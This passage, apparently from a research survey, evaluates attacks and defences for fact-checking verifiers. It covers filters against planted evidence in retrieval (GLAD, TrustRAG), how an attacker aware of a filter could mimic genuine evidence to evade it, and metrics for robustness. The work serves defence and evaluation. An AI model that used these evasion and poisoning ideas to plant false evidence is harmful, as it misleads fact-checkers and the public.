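The verifier was DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five random seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds. Nomic and Qwen2 are the embedding models in the retriever.

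| Dataset and retriever | Clean | Contaminated | TrustRAG | RAGDefender | GLAD | GLAD on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | .556 ± .030 | .519 ± .026 | .545 ± .027 | .507 ± .076 | .570 ± .016 | .561 ± .032 |
| RAWFC, Qwen2 | .574 ± .019 | .533 ± .049 | .563 ± .037 | .533 ± .024 | .563 ± .016 | .562 ± .035 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | .271 ± .010 | .140 ± .019 | .201 ± .012 | .151 ± .021 | .236 ± .022 | .270 ± .009 |
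| LIAR-RAW, Qwen2 | .266 ± .015 | .133 ± .012 | .226 ± .012 | .137 ± .010 | .239 ± .020 | .269 ± .017 |

On LIAR-RAW, contamination halved the score. GLAD recovered 73% of the loss with the Nomic retriever and 80% with Qwen2, while TrustRAG recovered 47% and 70%, respectively. GLAD's lead over TrustRAG is clear with Nomic but within the variation between seeds with Qwen2. RAGDefender recovered less than a tenth of the loss.

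The RAWFC results are much less informative because contamination lowered F1 by only about 0.04, roughly the size of the variation between seeds. GLAD's 139% recovery rate with the Nomic retriever is an artifact of dividing by such a small loss.

On uncontaminated data, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, which is within the variation between seeds. This is the most encouraging result, because an operator who doesn't know whether an attack is under way could leave the filter on. It would mean more with a verifier that depended heavily on its evidence, since a model that makes little use of 20 sentences won't do much worse when the filter removes ten. Testing the verifier on claims alone would help show how much it depends on the evidence.

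GLAD caught 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, TrustRAG 54% to 72% and RAGDefender 27% to 38%. But GLAD always discards half of the sentences it receives, and discarding half at random would catch about 50% of the planted ones. The word-pattern score alone caught only 17% to 27%, so planted sentences usually had more typical vocabulary than genuine ones. Adding that score to the coherence score still raised detection by 8 to 14 points, and it isn't obvious why.

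One model generated all the false text, with no information about the filter. Qazi and colleagues describe this as the easier setting. An attacker who knew about GLAD could match the wording of the honest evidence while keeping the false content, and the team consider a test against such an attacker the most pressing next step.

### When the odd one out is right

GLAD treats agreement as a sign of honesty, but a true report can be in the minority. Suppose 17 of the 20 retrieved sentences repeat a mistaken early news story and three carry the correction in different words. The part of the word-pattern score that depends on cluster size, where a higher value counts against a sentence, is $0.4\times(1-3/20)=0.34$ for the correction and $0.4\times(1-17/20)=0.06$ for the mistake. The correction is also likely to score worse on coherence. Because GLAD keeps only ten sentences, the correction might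 never reach the verifier.

The small change in F1 on clean data doesn't rule this out, because an average over thousands of claims can hide a few such cases. Contradictory evidence is common. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that searches for 25% of open-domain questions return it, even when the question is unambiguous.

This kind of filter may also miss false evidence that differs from the truth only in a number. Two sentences that put Prius sales at 4.7 million and 5.264 million have nearly the same words and probably nearly the same vectors, so neither stands out. If an attacker plants enough text, as in the heaviest Fact2Fiction attack, the true evidence becomes the outlier. RAGDefender's opposite assumption might work better there, but it would also make genuine reports that agree with each other look suspicious.

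Wei and colleagues argue that retrieval should consider each passage's source. This could preserve a reliable outlet's correction that a coherence filter would drop, provided the attacker can't also forge sources.

### Searching by words and by meaning

Quin+, a 2021 system, changes the search for evidence rather than the retrieved text. It combines BM25, which matches words, with a dense retriever, which compares meanings. Liu and colleagues list it among the defences against altered evidence, but they found tests of those defences against only two of the 13 attacks that alter evidence.

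One attack adds web pages that share many words with a claim but neither support nor refute it. Word matching ranks these pages highly, so they displace useful evidence. A second score based on meaning can lower their rank, while word matching still finds exact names that the meaning-based score may not distinguish from similar ones. Liu and colleagues report that combining the two scores finds relevant articles earlier and improves verdicts on the dataset built for this attack.

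False pages are a much harder problem than irrelevant ones. An invented article about Prius sales would contain the claim's words and match its meaning, so both scores would rank it near the top. Hybrid search improves the chance of also retrieving the genuine sales figures, but the verifier still has to decide which source to rely on.

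## How should robustness and ordinary accuracy be measured together?

A fair comparison scores the same trained verifier on ordinary claims and on altered versions of them, using labels that people have checked, and weights the two scores by how often altered inputs are likely to occur. Few published results allow such a comparison. Even the baseline is uncertain, since the reported accuracy of an ordinary BERT verifier on symmetric pairs ranges from 55% to 75%, and this 20-point range is larger than the gains reported for most defences.

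### Potency and resilience

An attack can seem powerful only because its claims are nonsense or carry the wrong label. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) proposed two scores that account for such faulty claims. Potency measures the damage an attack does across several systems, and resilience measures how well one system withstands several attacks.

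Let $f_{s,a}$ be the score of system $s$ on attack $a$, from 0 to 1. Let $c_a$ be the attack's correctness rate, which is the share of its claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules of the task. For a set of systems $S$ and a set of attacks $A$,

$$\text{Potency}(a)=c_a\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big(1-f_{s,a}\big),\qquad \text{Resilience}(s)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}c_a\,f_{s,a}}{\sum_{a\in A}c_a}.$$

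Suppose two systems face two attacks and get these scores:

| | Correctness rate | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Attack B | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Attack B causes more failures than attack A, 60% on average compared with 50%. But attack B's potency is 0.5 × 60% = 30%, while attack A's is 0.9 × 50% = 45%. System 1 has a resilience of (0.9 × 60% + 0.5 × 50%) / 1.4, or about 56%, and System 2 has a resilience of about 36%.

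The formulas are meant to give credit only for valid claims, but they scale the score down as if systems failed equally often on valid and invalid claims, rather than removing the invalid ones. Suppose all the invalid claims in attack B are mislabelled, and System 1 gives the right verdict on each. The test counts those verdicts as errors, so a score of 50% means that System 1 got every valid claim right. The formula still gives the attack a potency of 25% against that system.

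Discarding invalid claims before scoring avoids this. The organisers of the FEVER 2.0 contest did so when they broke down results by kind of claim. Someone has to read every claim to find the invalid ones, which is feasible for a test of a thousand claims.

Thorne and colleagues instead estimated each correctness rate from a blind check of about 100 claims. They ran five attacks against six systems and scored the systems with the FEVER score, which requires complete evidence as well as the right verdict. All figures are percentages.

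| Source of the claims | Average failure rate | Correctness rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
| Ordinary claims, no attack | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| Replacement rules based on a verifier's answers to 9,999 claims | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| The same method with 1,000 claims | 53.90 | 55.0 | 29.65 |
| Replacement rules from a sentiment classifier | 47.36 | 50.0 | 23.68 |
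| Synonyms and machine paraphrase | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

The paraphrasing attack caused the most failures, but only about a third of its claims were valid, so it ranked last. Checking 100 claims leaves an uncertainty of up to ten percentage points either way, so the difference between correctness rates of 62.5% and 55.0% could be due to chance.

Potency also includes errors that the systems would have made without an attack. Ordinary claims had a potency of 43.46%, higher than four of the five attacks. A developer needs to know how many errors an attack adds, which requires scores for the same claims before and after the attack changes them.

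Resilience can also mislead when compared with the official FEVER score, because the two are calculated on different claims. Papelo, a system from the first FEVER contest, had a resilience of 58.66%, higher than its official score of 57.04%. Yet on the claims that the hand-written rules altered, Papelo scored 73.87% before the change and 56.36% after it. NSMN, the contest winner, fell from 68.77% to 48.85%. The correctness weights matter much less, since a plain average over the five attacks would change no system's resilience by more than about 1.4 points and would not change the ranking.

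### Getting both halves of a pair right

Average accuracy gives half credit to a verifier that ignores the evidence. Pair consistency gives it none, because a contrastive pair counts as a success only if both verdicts are right. For $m$ claims $c_j$, each with evidence $e_j$ and altered evidence $e'_j$,

$$\text{Consistency}(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[f(c_j,e_j)=y_j]\;\mathbf{1}[f(c_j,e'_j)=y'_j].$$

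This is strict robust accuracy with just two permitted versions of each input. Three invented verifiers, each tested on 100 pairs, show how it differs from the average:

| Verifier | Both right | One right | Neither right | Average accuracy | Pair consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the evidence | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Often repeats its verdict | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 60% |
| Usually follows the evidence | 78 | 4 | 18 | 80% | 78% |

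The last two have the same average but need different fixes. One often fails to change its verdict when the evidence changes, and the other changes it but sometimes gets both versions wrong.

If the average accuracy on complete pairs is $a$, consistency can be anywhere from $2a-1$ (or zero, when $a$ is below a half) to $a$. BERT scored 74.77% on the later symmetric pairs, so its consistency could be anywhere from about 50% to 75%. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 91.01%, which gives a narrower range of 82% to 91%. Anyone who has the individual verdicts can calculate the exact figure without further experiments.

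The VitaminC experiments reported a similar but more lenient measure, the share of verdicts that changed. A verifier that answers REFUTES and then SUPPORTS gets credit even if the correct answers were SUPPORTS and then REFUTES.

A verifier can score high on consistency by matching words, without understanding the text. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* gives an example that pairs the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" with evidence that calls Roth an English actor and director. The invented claim and its matching evidence both say "American" instead. A program that only checked whether the nationality in the claim also appeared in the evidence would get all four combinations right. Consistency rules out reliance on the claim alone, and grouping the same four cases by evidence rules out reliance on the evidence alone, but neither check rules out word matching.

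### Why BERT scores 55% in one paper and 75% in another

The MIT team behind the symmetric pairs released them in two versions. On the dataset's GitHub page, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) also reran their original experiment with five random seeds. The table gives BERT's accuracy after ordinary FEVER training, with the spread between runs where the source reports one:

| Source | Test pairs | Accuracy, % |
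|---|---|---|
| *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* | Version 1, generated pairs | 58.3 |
| Schuster and colleagues, rerun | Generated pairs | 57.46 ± 1.6 |
| *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* | Probably version 1 | 56.49 |
| Sanh and colleagues | Probably version 1 | 55.13 ± 1.5 |
| *Mind the Trade-off* | Version 1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 |
| *Mind the Trade-off* | Version 2 | 64.4 ± 0.6 |
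| Thorne and Vlachos | Version 2 | 74.77 ± 1.4 |

"Probably" means that the paper names no version but compares its score with results from the first one.

Version 1 has 956 pairs, and the MIT team's 58.3% leaves out the 239 original FEVER pairs. Version 2 has 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs. Since 712 is divisible by four but not by three, the second version probably keeps the originals, which are much easier. If BERT scores 57.9% on three generated pairs and 85.8%, its ordinary accuracy, on the original, the average for the group is

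$$\frac{3\times 57.9+85.8}{4}=64.9.$$

*Mind the Trade-off* reports almost exactly that for version 2. Counting the originals could therefore explain the whole difference between the two versions, although version 2 also contains new cases.

It doesn't explain the other ten points between 64.4% and 74.77%, and none of these papers does either. ESIM also scored much higher for Thorne and Vlachos (68.37%) than for the MIT team (55.9%), which suggests that the cause is the training set-up, not BERT. The difference may come from the NOT ENOUGH INFO training examples. The MIT team's training files use a retriever to choose the evidence for these, so it looks like real evidence. Thorne and Vlachos used random sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim, which should be easier to recognise as irrelevant. A verifier trained on the easier kind may answer NOT ENOUGH INFO less often on symmetric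 pairs, where that answer is always wrong. Counting how often each verifier gives each of the three verdicts on these pairs would test this guess.

The number of labels can matter. When Xu, Liu and colleagues dropped NOT ENOUGH INFO from the training data, ordinary BERT scored 72.08% on the generated pairs, about 14 points above most of the figures in the table. Clean accuracy figures also cover different label sets. BERT's 86.2% in the MIT paper covers only SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims, while the 86.88% that Thorne and Vlachos report covers all three labels.

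These choices affect the apparent size of an improvement as well as the baseline. Product of experts gained 9.8 points in the paper that introduced it for FEVER. In *Mind the Trade-off*, it gained 3.8 points on version 1 and 1.1 on version 2. The gain should shrink somewhat on version 2 if a quarter of it consists of original pairs, because the method can't gain much on those pairs and may lose accuracy.

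### Tuning, seeds and copying errors

A developer who picks a method's settings by its score on the robustness test will overstate the gain. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* gives an example using debiased focal loss. Earlier work had chosen models by their scores on HANS, a language-inference test in which shared words don't reveal the answer, so Karimi Mahabadi's team did the same for comparison. With the method's default setting, BERT scored 69.26% on HANS and 83.95% on MNLI, which measures ordinary accuracy. With the setting that did best on HANS, the same method scored 71.95% on HANS and 82.76% on MNLI.

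Version 2 of the symmetric pairs has a separate development set so that developers can avoid this, and Thorne and Vlachos used it to choose their settings.

Random variation between runs is large enough to hide or create many of the published gains. If a method's score has a standard deviation of 1.6 points across runs, the difference between two methods run once each has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so a four-point gap can easily arise by chance. With five runs each, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores falls to about one point.

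In the MIT team's rerun, re-weighting raised accuracy on the generated pairs from 57.46% to 61.62%, a gain too large to be explained by the choice of seeds. Accuracy on ordinary claims went from 85.85% to 85.95%, whereas the original paper had reported a loss of 1.6 points for BERT. So at least part of the best-known example of lost ordinary accuracy on FEVER may have been due to chance variation in single runs.

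More runs can't make up for a small test set. At 75% accuracy, 712 independent pairs would give a standard error of 1.6 points, but these pairs come in related groups, so they aren't independent.

Some errors arise when papers copy each other's results. Sanh and colleagues list 57.46% as the MIT team's score with product of experts, but it is the plain baseline's score in the rerun. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list 86.2% and 58.3% as GPT-3.5-Turbo's results on FEVER and the symmetric pairs, but those are BERT's results from 2019, before GPT-3.5-Turbo existed. A reader who trusted these figures would conclude that a much larger model had made no progress over BERT.

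### How many altered inputs justify a loss?

Once both scores are available, the choice between two verifiers depends on how often altered inputs occur. If a share $q$ of inputs is altered, expected accuracy is

$$A(q)=(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}}+q\,A_{\text{robust}}.$$

Suppose verifier 2 is worse than verifier 1 on ordinary inputs and better on altered ones. It becomes the better choice when $q$ exceeds

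$$q^*=\frac{\text{clean loss}}{\text{clean loss}+\text{robust gain}}.$$

As an example, the table shows four of the BERT models that Thorne and Vlachos trained, some with symmetric pairs and some without. "Consolidation" means fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation. The last four columns give expected accuracy in percent for different values of $q$.

| Training | Clean | Symmetric | 1% altered | 10% | 50% | 80% |
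|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.88 | 74.77 | 86.8 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| Merged | 86.87 | 79.24 | 86.8 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Consolidation | 82.23 | 85.11 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.82 | 87.07 | 78.9 | 79.6 | 82.9 | 85.4 |

Merging lowers accuracy by 0.01 points on FEVER and raises it by 4.47 on the pairs, so it beats the original model once more than about 0.2% of inputs are altered. Consolidation scores another 4.64 points lower on FEVER and 5.87 higher on the pairs, so it beats merging once more than 44% of inputs are altered. Plain fine-tuning overtakes consolidation at about 64%. A fifth model, fine-tuned with an equal penalty on every parameter, is the best between roughly 60% and 72%. For a public service that mostly receives ordinary claims, merging is the obvious choice.

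The 0.2% figure is much less certain than it looks. The two models' clean scores vary by 0.5 points between runs, so a difference of 0.01 points shows only that merging caused no measurable loss in clean score. If the true loss were 0.6 points, which five runs can't rule out, the break-even point would be 12%. The 44% figure is more certain because both the loss and the gain are large compared with the variation between runs.

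The calculation is only an illustration, because the two tests use different labels. The symmetric pairs include no NOT ENOUGH INFO cases, so if real altered inputs included claims with insufficient evidence, the fine-tuned models would probably do worse than the table suggests. The calculation also uses the symmetric pairs to represent all alterations, but a verifier that does well on them may still fail on a persuasive rewrite or a planted article.

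Nor do all errors cost the same. Suppose an error on an altered input does $k$ times as much harm as one on an ordinary input. Consolidation then beats merging when

$$\frac{q}{1-q}>\frac{4.64}{5.87\,k}.$$

With $k=1$, this gives the same 44%. The break-even point drops to 14% with $k=5$ and to 7% with $k=10$. A fact-checking team that expects a few coordinated attacks on important claims might reasonably choose the model with the lower average accuracy.

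The kind of error also matters, because a wrong NOT ENOUGH INFO verdict may only send a claim to a human checker, while a wrong SUPPORTS verdict could put a false claim into print. Fine-tuning on pairs without the NOT ENOUGH INFO label may replace the first kind of error with the second, and a single accuracy figure would not show this. Separate tables of correct labels against verdicts for ordinary and altered inputs would let each user decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

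In practice, $q$, the share of altered inputs, also changes. Someone who finds a rewrite that gets a wrong verdict will use it again, so $q$ is likely to rise fastest for the verifier that handles altered inputs worst.

### Thirteen attacks out of 53

Average robust accuracy also depends on which attacks a test includes. Liu and colleagues counted 53 attacks on fact-checking systems in September 2025 and found defences tested against 13 of them:

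| Target | Attacks | With a tested defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 38 | 10 |
| Evidence | 13 | 2 |
| Claim-evidence pair | 2 | 1 |

The defences cover the attacks unevenly. Eight of them address the symmetric pairs, which count as a single attack, while 40 other attacks have no defence. Seven of the ten claim attacks are on the list because of one repair by Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, who also wrote those attacks.

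A defence can be tested and still fail. That repair left accuracy on claims about the order of events from several pages at 3.3%, and the survey counts this attack among the 13 while calling it unsolved. But the survey may have missed some defences, because Liu and colleagues looked for highly cited ones from the previous five years. The count also predates the 2026 work on filtering planted evidence.

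At that time, Liu and colleagues found no shared benchmark with standard models, measures and limits on what an attacker may change. Without one, readers can't tell which defence is better if one paper reports 80% robust accuracy and another reports 70%.

### Attacks designed against the defence

A shared set of altered claims would make results easier to compare, but the set would be fixed, whereas an opponent can look for new inputs that defeat a specific defence once it is public. Adaptive testing simulates this by letting an attacker who knows how the defence works search for errors in the defended system.

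The 2019 experiments show why this matters, even though they involved no special defences. One of the attacks searches for paraphrases that change a model's answer and turns them into general replacement rules. Thorne and colleagues derived two sets of rules from NSMN's answers, one using 1,000 FEVER claims and the other using 9,999. A third set came from a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. These are the FEVER scores of the four strongest systems, in percent:

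| System | Rules from the sentiment model | Rules from NSMN, 1,000 claims | Rules from NSMN, 9,999 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 64.56 | 53.35 | 47.85 |
| Papelo | 68.67 | 62.66 | 58.26 |
| HexaF | 62.86 | 55.06 | 50.15 |
| Enhanced ESIM | 62.26 | 48.05 | 46.75 |

NSMN, the system the attacker had studied, scored almost 17 points lower on the rules aimed at it than on the unrelated rules. That was the largest difference of any system, and it moved NSMN from second place to third. The other systems also did worse on the rules aimed at NSMN, so an attack developed on one verifier can work on another. The three sets contain different claims with different correctness rates, which may explain some of the gap.

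The search over 1,000 claims took about a day. The full search took more than two months, and its rules did more damage and were apparently valid more often. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without a statement of how hard the attacker tried.

When a system has a defence, the search for adversarial inputs has to target that defence. CLEVER subtracts a claim-only model's prediction from the verifier's, so an adaptive test would look for claims on which the subtraction reverses a correct verdict. A filter such as GLAD, which removes passages unlike the rest, needs a test with planted passages written to resemble the genuine ones.

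Some work from 2026 does part of this. For example, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues scored verifiers on the worst of 15 persuasive rewrites. People also need to check the labels of the claims that such a test selects, because label errors may be more common among them than in a random sample of all the rewrites.

Researchers should develop separate attacks against the defended and undefended verifiers, with the same number of queries and the same limits on rewording. Otherwise the comparison will favour whichever verifier the attacker studied less. They should also score both verifiers on the original claims, because a defended verifier can avoid accepting false claims by rejecting every claim.
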